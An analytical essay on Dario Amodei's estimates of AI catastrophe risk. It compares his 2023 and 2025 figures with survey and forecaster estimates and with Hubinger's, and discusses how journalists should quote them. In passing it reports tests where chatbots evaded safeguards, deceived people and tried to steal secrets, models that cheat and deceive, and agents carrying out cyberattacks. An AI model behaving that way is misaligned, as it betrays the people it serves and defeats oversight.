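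## Judging whether the 2025 figure is a change of view

Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe went from "10 to 25 percent" in October 2023 to "25 percent" in September 2025. He may have been restating the same belief, or his belief may have changed. A restatement is more likely, but a small increase in his worry could also have led him to say "25 percent".

Several things could explain why Amodei said 10–25 percent in 2023 and 25 percent in 2025. He may have leaned towards the upper part of his range all along and repeated that view on stage. He may have become more worried. He may have rounded the range to its top because his host wanted a single number. Or he may have been answering a different question in 2025, about a wider set of bad outcomes. More than one of these can be true. For example, he may have become slightly more worried and also rounded up.

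The 2025 figure of 25 percent could be a restatement, because it is consistent with the 2023 range of 10–25 percent. But it is at the top of that range, so readers who had assumed a figure nearer the middle have reason to raise it.

### The earlier 25 percent that Axios mentioned

The original news story, Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly*, says Amodei had been "on the record with a (p)doom number of 25% in the past". If he had already given that figure, his answer to VandeHei was not new, but the story doesn't name the earlier occasion.

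Axios most likely meant the 2023 range. Three months before the summit, an Axios column described Amodei as "on the record pegging p(doom)" at 10 to 25 percent, nearly the same phrase as in the September story. The September story also repeats the column's figure for Elon Musk's estimate, "as high as 20%", and its sentence from Sundar Pichai's interview with Lex Fridman. Its writer probably took the background from the column and kept only the top of Amodei's range, as The Blaze and NewsBusters had done in 2023.

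If Axios was shortening the range, its remark isn't evidence that Amodei had given the single number before, though he may have said 25 percent on some other occasion. The remark shows only that a reporter who covered the event didn't think his answer was news.

### How large a rise it would be

If Amodei did become more worried, the size of the change is easiest to see in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This is because evidence multiplies odds. News that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't should double a person's odds of catastrophe, whatever they were before.

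The midpoint of Amodei's 2023 range is 17.5 percent, which gives odds of 17.5/82.5, or about 0.21. The odds for 25 percent are 25/75, or about 0.33. Going from one to the other multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The factor depends a good deal on the starting point:

| Starting probability | Odds | Factor needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (bottom of the 2023 range) | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| 15% (middle of the "maybe 10% or 20%" he gave in July 2023) | 0.18 | 1.9 |
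| 17.5% (middle of the 2023 range) | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 25% (top of the 2023 range) | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Amodei never said that the middle of the range was his best guess, so 1.6 is only a reasonable central case.

It doesn't take much evidence to raise the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 1.6. In June 2025, as Axios mentioned in the same story, Anthropic published a study in which chatbots evaded safeguards, deceived people and tried to steal corporate secrets in fictional test scenarios. To use invented numbers, if researchers had an 80 percent chance of finding such behaviour in a world heading for catastrophe and a 50 percent chance otherwise, that study alone would justify the move from 17.5 to 25 percent. Amodei had two years of news to learn from, so it would not be surprising if his estimate had moved this far, though some of the news was good and could have lowered it.

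The change is also small compared with his uncertainty. The 2023 range runs from 10 to 25 percent, a threefold difference in odds, so he could have become somewhat more worried while staying within it, perhaps without noticing that his view had changed.

### Two years without a catastrophe

If the 2023 figure had a fixed end date, time alone should have lowered it. Suppose it covered the ten years from October 2023 and the hazard was the same every year. By the time of the Washington summit, almost two of those years had passed safely. The chance of getting through the remaining eight is the chance of getting through all ten, raised to the power 8/10. The risk that remains is therefore

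1 − 0.90^0.8 = 8 percent at the bottom of the range, and

1 − 0.75^0.8 = 21 percent at the top.

Someone who gave 10 to 25 percent in 2023 and learned nothing except that two years had passed should have given 8 to 21 percent in 2025. If Amodei was still counting to October 2033, his 25 percent would be slightly above the top of that range. The midpoint would have dropped to about 14 percent, and a rise from there to 25 percent would double the odds.

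This argument depends on both assumptions, and Amodei probably made neither. If he meant "the next ten years" each time he spoke, the period had moved forward by 2025, and a constant yearly hazard gives the same total risk as in 2023. If he meant the years around the arrival of powerful AI, which is the most likely of the three candidate periods, the two safe years should barely change his estimate, because he never expected the danger to come that early. If the hazard was 0.5 percent in each of those years, getting through them safely would lower a total risk of 25 percent only to 24.2 percent.

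A rolling period could even raise the number without a change of view. Suppose a forecaster puts the total risk from powerful AI at 25 percent but isn't sure when the technology will arrive. In 2023 she thinks 70 percent of that risk falls within the next ten years, so her ten-year figure is 17.5 percent. By 2025 she has learned nothing new about AI, but the ten-year window now ends in 2035 instead of 2033 and covers 85 percent of the risk, so her figure rises to just over 21 percent.

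### Two questions and two events

According to Axios, VandeHei asked Amodei for his "p(doom) number" in 2025, and people asked for a number tend to give just one. The 2023 podcast ran nearly two hours, so Amodei had time to give a range.

He may also have chosen 25 because it is a round number. Someone who rounds risks to the nearest quarter would call anything between 12.5 and 37.5 percent "25 percent", which covers most of the 2023 range. Two months before the summit, he had put the chance that AI models would stop improving at "maybe 20 or 25%". He seems to use numbers around there for things he thinks are unlikely but wants people to take seriously.

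The two estimates also cover different events. The 2025 wording, which TechRadar quotes in full, is broad enough to include bad futures without any single catastrophe. Someone who assigns a 17.5 percent chance to a civilization-scale catastrophe, and another 7.5 percent to futures that are terrible in some slower way, could give both of Amodei's answers without changing their view.

A civilization-scale catastrophe surely counts as things going really, really badly, so its probability can't be higher than the 25 percent he gave for that broader event in 2025, but it can be anything lower. Every number in the 2023 range is therefore consistent with the 2025 statement, which doesn't even rule out that he had become less worried about the event he described in 2023.

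His estimates for good outcomes give the same result. In 2023 he gave a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything "goes fine", and in 2025 a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well". A future that goes really, really well also goes fine, so the chance of "fine" in 2025 was at least 75 percent. If he chose these words carefully, he had become more confident of an excellent future even though he seemed to move to the pessimistic end of his earlier range. He probably didn't choose them that carefully, but the same doubt applies to reading the 25 percent chance of a bad outcome as a rise.

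### Estimates between and since

An estimate from 2024 or early 2025 could show whether Amodei moved gradually towards 25 percent, but he doesn't seem to have given one. In February 2025 he spoke for much of an hour on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025). The episode's description mentions his "hopes and fears for this technology over the next two years" but no probability. His best-known number from that spring was about unemployment and entry-level white-collar jobs rather than catastrophe.

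The June 2025 Axios column is more informative. It was about p(doom) and drew on a recent interview with Amodei, so its writers had good reason to print a new figure if he had given them one, but they printed 10 to 25 percent. If he revised his estimate and told anybody, he most likely did so in the three months before the summit.

The best evidence from after the summit is the Bloomberg film, in which Amodei let Emily Chang attribute the 10 to 25 percent range to him. He had given VandeHei the 25 percent figure more recently than the range, and if he thought of it as his new estimate, he could easily have told Chang.

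In the transcript of *Inside Anthropic*, when Chang brought up the plane about a minute later, Chang and Amodei both spoke only of 25 percent, and neither remarked that they had dropped the rest of the range. This is a small example of how Amodei could have moved from 10–25 percent to 25 percent in 2025. He is willing to use the top of the range when the conversation calls for a single number.

The website that hosts the transcripts goes further, stating in its summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the longer cut of the interview, that he "reaffirmed" the 10 to 25 percent. That is probably too strong. The site places the figure 40 seconds after Chang's question about Oppenheimer, and in the shorter film Chang gives the range at almost exactly that point. Amodei accepted the number, which is weaker than offering it himself. Interviewees often let inexact descriptions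 of their views pass, and correcting this one would have meant telling viewers that he was at the alarming end of the range.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this evidence might count. Suppose a reader starts with a 25 percent chance that Amodei had become clearly more worried by 2025. The reader thinks there was a two in three chance that he would say "25 percent" on stage if he had, and a one in three chance if he hadn't, because he might have said 15 or 20 instead. Hearing "25 percent" then raises the reader's probability that he had become more worried to 40 percent. Suppose also that he would have let Chang's range stand half the time if he had become more worried, and nine times out of ten if he hadn't. Because he let it stand, the probability falls to 27 percent, close to the original 25.

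Readers who choose other plausible inputs will find it hard to get near certainty in either direction. Amodei could also have become more worried by September 2025 and less worried by the following spring. He told Chang that he was "increasingly optimistic" about getting through the transition, but he also said of the dangers that "it's getting to be a bigger and bigger risk".

The film also can't show what he thought by September, because it dates from before the events that changed his mind about slowing AI down. According to the transcript page for *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), Bloomberg released it on 10 June 2026, but a photo caption in Egypt Independent dates the interview to 30 April.

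That month he gave several interviews about AI's dangers. In one, broadcast by CBS Sunday Morning on 13 September, he called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign" and said "We need to slow down". The headline and summary of CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* (2026) contain strong language but no probability. Amodei's accusation that the industry lied shows that he thinks the public heard too little about the risks, but he could have thought so with an estimate of 10 percent.

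The day before, he had reportedly told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he agreed "more than he disagreed" with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. The report comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *We Asked Nine AI Models If They Want to Kill Everyone* (2026). AI models write the site's articles, and according to the same article, one of them produced quotations that didn't match their sources, so the wording needs checking against CNN's recording.

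Even if the quotation is right, it contains no estimate. Coxon had written that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Someone can believe that AI could do this whether they put the probability at 2 percent or 40 percent. Amodei gave no date with either of his own figures, so Coxon's deadline would be new for him, but someone who agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees may well disagree about the date.

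Two Axios explainers from September 2026, one of them by Scribner, use different figures, so Axios' journalists haven't treated the 2025 figure as a replacement for the earlier one. This is weak evidence about whether Amodei changed his view, because reporters often copy whichever figure they find first.

### Closer danger and the case for slowing down

Amodei's writing in 2026 is more urgent than anything he published in 2023, but that doesn't show that his probability has gone up. In January he wrote that the world was "considerably closer" to real danger than it had been in 2023. That is a statement about time, and a danger can get closer without becoming more likely, just as a surgical patient's chance of dying in the operation doesn't rise as the date approaches.

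Amodei's change of position on slowing down looks like better evidence. In January, he wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree to limit unchecked progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

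Amodei gave two reasons: the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, and AI having begun to speed up the development of its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, and compares safety research on the models of the time to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn a lot from them.

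A person can reverse his policy in this way without changing his estimate of the risk. Delaying AI also delays its medical benefits, which matters to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose, to use invented numbers, he thinks a year's delay in those benefits is as bad as 2 percentage points of catastrophic risk. In 2023, a year of extra research on weak models would have lowered the risk by half a point, too little to justify the delay. In 2026, a year of research on capable models would lower it by 5 points, which would justify the delay even if he put the overall risk at 25 percent in both years.

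His estimate probably changed a little, because both of his reasons for slowing down are bad news about the technology as well as arguments for a policy. The speed of progress can also affect the total, since people have less time to prepare if powerful AI arrives sooner. The video that accompanies CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"* (2026) has a title to the effect that he didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress. A forecaster might put the risk at 20 percent if society gets ten years and 30 percent if it gets three. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her overall forecast is 25 percent. If she becomes 80 percent sure of the short period, it rises to 28 percent. News about timing can therefore raise the overall probability, but in this example a large change in when she expects the danger raises her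 forecast by only 3 points.

None of this can explain a rise between 2023 and 2025, because Amodei dates his change of mind to the few months before September 2026, a year after he spoke to VandeHei. In January 2026 he was still calling a substantial slowdown untenable. If he had become much more worried by the time of the Washington summit, that worry hadn't yet changed what he wanted governments to do about the pace of AI.

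### What would show a revision

The clearest evidence would be Amodei saying that he used to believe one number and now believes another. He is willing to say such things, as when he opened his September 2026 essay by saying he had become convinced of something new and explained why at length. But in the published quotations, he gave VandeHei the 25 percent figure without mentioning the earlier range or any reason for leaving it.

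A number outside the 10–25 percent range would be the next best evidence of a change of view. If Amodei said 40 percent, neither rounding nor the passage of time could explain the difference. Listeners would still have to check that he meant the same event, because he might be counting outcomes he left out in 2023, such as mass unemployment or a dictatorship. A figure of 5 percent for things going "really, really badly" would be easier to interpret. That event includes a civilization-scale catastrophe, so he would have to think the catastrophe was at most 5 percent likely, which is half the bottom of his old range.

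The best test would be for an interviewer to read him his own sentence from 2023 and ask whether the number has changed. Chang came close, but she asked instead whether Anthropic might cause the collapse. She did ask him whether his estimate for jobs had changed. A year after he had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, she asked whether it was "still 50% or is it higher", and he answered that he didn't know exactly but was "still the same order of concern". If he thinks about catastrophe in the same way, he may not see any difference between 17.5 percent, the midpoint of his 2023 range, and 25 percent.

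## Comparing and quoting the figures correctly

Journalists often list Amodei's figures with other people's. In Scribner's list, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at around 20 percent, and Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. The list also includes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

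Such a list ranks people from most to least worried only if they all had the same event, period and condition in mind, though most readers will take it as a ranking regardless. A few estimates of AI risk come with explicit terms, and comparing them with Amodei's shows how much is missing from his.

### A survey with two conditions

The survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which gave 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, states all three. Saeri, Graham and colleagues describe it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible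 to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. The 21.5 percent is the average number of points that "dangerous capabilities" received at the catastrophic level.

In the survey, catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to civilization that is hard to quantify, such as the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech told the experts to go by the worst type of harm, so a computer failure that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and Covid-19 killed several million people, but neither was a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization", as Amodei put it in 2023. An expert could therefore answer 21.5 percent in the survey and still think that a catastrophe in Amodei's sense was very unlikely by 2030.

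The 21.5 percent assumes "business as usual", meaning that organizations and governments continue their existing practices but take no additional measures against AI risks. That is close to an estimate given no further action. The researchers also asked about a second scenario, in which organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The experts' estimates fell for every risk, and Saeri and colleagues report these among the larger drops:

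| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |

For dangerous capabilities, assuming pragmatic efforts instead of business as usual halves the odds, from about 0.27 to 0.14. The odds implied by Amodei's 2025 figure are only about 1.6 times those at the middle of his 2023 range. If he had assumed pragmatic efforts in 2023 and business as usual in 2025, that difference alone could explain the increase.

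The gap is a rough measure, because the researchers described the second scenario only briefly and admit that experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask how likely each scenario was, so the survey contains no unconditional forecast. Someone who accepted both averages and thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only ones possible would get about 17 percent.

The paper follows its 21.5 percent average with a range of 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This is a confidence interval, which shows roughly how far the average might have moved if the researchers had recruited a different set of similar experts. It doesn't measure how unsure any one expert was or how much the experts disagreed, and they disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent looks similar, but it expresses his own uncertainty.

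Amodei's estimates also cover AI as a whole, while the 21.5 percent figure covers one of 24 risks. Adding the 24 percentages together wouldn't give an overall figure because the risks overlap, and the researchers didn't ask for the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe.

News stories can omit the conditions attached to even a carefully worded estimate. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm "that could kill millions". That opening includes the five-year period but leaves out the business-as-usual assumption, and a reader would not guess from it that a purely financial loss could count.

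### Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent came out of an argument on social media. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and he thought the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. Some people suspected a publicity stunt ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

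Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that people at Anthropic sincerely think AI might kill everyone. He put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade", according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He added that the risk from present models was low, but that he worried about superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves.

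Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* prints statements by Coxon, Hubinger and a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, one after another, and they are easy to mistake for a single claim. Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which most people would take to mean around 2030. Hubinger, the only one of the three to give a probability, gave it for the decade ending in September 2036. Marks made a broader claim, that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years.

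Other outlets soon mixed them up. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and adds Coxon's date, which makes the forecast much more alarming than Hubinger's. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, correctly credits Hubinger but drops "more than" and adds "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's quoted words contain no such condition, though he did say that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which Maxwell may have had in mind.

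We can't tell from Amodei's 25 percent and Hubinger's 10 percent which of them is more worried. Hubinger was estimating the chance of extinction within ten years, and he gave only a minimum, so his actual estimate might be above 25 percent. He must think the chance of things going "really, really badly" in that time, which includes extinction, is at least as high, but he could put it at 15 percent or at 50. Amodei could think that extinction accounts for most of his 25 percent or for very little of it.

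### Older estimates

Hubinger's estimate is defined precisely enough to compare with the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Hubinger gave more than three times that for a period that ends some 64 years sooner. Extending the period can't lower the probability, so he must be more pessimistic about extinction than those forecasters were, though some of them may have changed their minds since. Amodei's estimates can't be compared this way because he gave no figure for extinction.

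The tournament also shows how much the size of the event matters. Its threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the 2025 survey, and its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The survey's 21.5 percent is about 60 times the highest of these. The thresholds don't explain the whole difference, because the two groups also differed. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts are specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, that worried people may be more willing to answer such a survey, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than proven forecasters.

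The research group AI Impacts surveys machine-learning researchers. In the 2022 edition, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. When the question specified that the cause was humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10 percent. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because disasters caused by loss of control are only some of the disasters AI could cause. Perhaps the more specific question helped people imagine how a disaster could happen. Since a change of wording doubled the typical answer, it would be risky to read much into the difference between Amodei's answers to Bartlett and VandeHei.

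Nolan calls the survey's 10 percent "close to" Hubinger's figure. The numbers are close, but Hubinger's covers ten years, and Nolan gives no end date for the survey's question.

Set out with their terms, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | Number | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, first scenario | 21.5% | over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | no additional measures |
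| Saeri and colleagues, second scenario | 12% | the same | 2025–2030 | pragmatic efforts |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years from September 2026 | none stated |
| Forecasting tournament | about 3% | human extinction from AI | to 2100 | none reported |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 5% | extinction or similarly severe outcomes | none reported | none reported |
| **Amodei, 2023** | 10–25% | catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | none stated | none stated |
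| **Amodei, 2025** | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated |

### Whether to quote such numbers at all

Gold (2026), a software engineer responding to Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to using such figures at all, because a probability suggests expertise and evidence that don't exist. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could compare earlier outbreaks and study populations, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. When journalists hear "10%" from the head of a company's alignment science team, they assume it is an expert's measurement, but it comes mostly from personal judgment. Gold thinks AI poses serious risks and that researchers should warn people about them without giving probabilities.

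Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a similar complaint about Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports him as saying that the figure rests on neither science nor research, and that coming from a scientist doesn't make it scientific. Hinton had already conceded most of this in August 2026, when he called such estimates a wild guess and a "gut feeling". In October he replied to Huang in the Guardian that he wasn't trying to predict anything, only to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said you wouldn't get into a car if you were told it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also joined 400 scientists that month in calling for a global body to contain AI.

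Gold is right about the evidence, and right that many readers will give these numbers too much authority. Axios makes a related point, that people in AI labs may use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology nobody has seen before. Listeners misunderstand it if they take it as a measured failure rate, like an aircraft's.

But leaving out the number usually makes the misunderstanding worse. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

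Gold's own wording has the same problem, because he and Hubinger would both sign a statement that AI poses serious risks. Gold thinks it irresponsible to claim in public that the chance of extinction within a decade is more than 10 percent. Readers know about the disagreement only because Hubinger gave a number. Gold accepts that such probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, which is most of what anyone needs Amodei's estimates for.

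Rough numbers can also be wrong, so they have some content. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent seemed a reasonable estimate and that 1 percent would be silly, though nobody knows how to work it out, according to 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He would have no grounds for preferring one number to the other if they meant nothing. A decision also may not need much precision. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The survey's estimates for dangerous capabilities exceed that threshold in both scenarios, so a regulator who accepted them could act without knowing which scenario was closer to the truth.

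Hinton's 10 to 20 percent has been reported as the chance of two different outcomes. In an interview that Fortune reported, it was the chance that AI systems will "take over". In accounts of his October interview, it was the chance that AI causes human extinction.

So it is reasonable to quote Amodei's figures, as long as the reader can tell that they are one person's guesses. Keeping his own words, "my chance" and "might be" in 2023 and "I think" in 2025, makes that clear enough and answers a good part of Gold's objection.

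### Five faulty sentences

Each of these sentences is invented, but all of them contain mistakes that are easy to make.

1. *"Amodei says there is a 25 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity."* Neither of his answers specified extinction. A correct version is: "Amodei said in September 2025 that he thought there was a 25 percent chance that things go 'really, really badly' with AI."

2. *"Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 10 to 25 percent."* The date comes from the title of the podcast episode. Write instead: "In October 2023, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe 'on the scale of human civilization' at 10 to 25 percent, without saying by when." It is tempting to replace 2030 with "in the coming years", but that adds a period too.

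3. *"Unless governments regulate AI, there is a one-in-four chance of disaster, Amodei warns."* He did not attach this condition to his estimate. Readers would conclude that the risk is much smaller if governments do regulate, which may be his view but isn't what the number says. The sentence should be: "Amodei, who supports regulating AI, has put the chance that things go 'really, really badly' at 25 percent." This gives both facts without making one depend on the other.

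4. *"Amodei's estimate has risen from 10 to 25 percent."* The word "from" turns a range into an increase. He gave both numbers in the same answer in 2023. A writer who wants to mention both occasions can say: "Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023 and a single figure of 25 percent in 2025, for a more loosely worded outcome. He did not say that his view had changed."

5. *"Amodei is more than twice as pessimistic as his own head of alignment science, who puts the risk at 10 percent."* This compares different events, and also drops Hubinger's "more than". It is better to print the two estimates with their terms and leave out the comparison: "Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Amodei has given 25 percent for things going 'really, really badly', with no time limit."

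Most of the corrected versions are longer, which makes them harder to fit in a headline. "Amodei: 25% chance AI goes 'really, really badly'" is accurate and about as short as the versions that mention extinction. The article should give the date of the statement, since both statements are more than a year old.

### Three questions for Amodei

An interviewer could clear up most of the uncertainty in a minute or two. Asking for his p(doom) again would not help, because he dislikes the term and it leaves the event undefined. These would do better:

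1. What is the mildest outcome that you would count as "really, really badly"?
2. By when?
3. Would your number be the same if nobody did any more about safety than they do today?

The first question is about the mildest outcome Amodei would count, because a list of the worst ones doesn't show which milder ones he includes. If he said "a terrorist attack that kills a million people", his 25 percent would cover far more outcomes than if he said "the permanent loss of democracy everywhere".

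He might answer the second question with a year, a period that starts when powerful AI arrives, or "ever". Any of these would do. If he chose a period starting with powerful AI, the interviewer would want to know how long it lasts, which Paul Christiano gave as ten years for his own estimate.

The third question is the most useful, and it can be asked without the words "conditional" and "unconditional". If Amodei said his number would be higher, the 25 percent must already allow for people doing more than they do now. If he said this was what he had meant, the 25 percent would be an estimate for present efforts, and the interviewer could ask what he expects to happen. He might say it would make no difference, but that would be hard to reconcile with his essays.

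An interviewer with more time could also ask Amodei the survey's question: if organizations and governments take no additional measures, how likely are dangerous AI capabilities to kill more than a million people, do more than $100 billion of damage or cause some comparable harm by 2030? He might find the question too narrow, since it leaves out much of what he worries about. But readers could compare his answer directly with the experts' 21.5 percent, because both would refer to the same event, period and condition.
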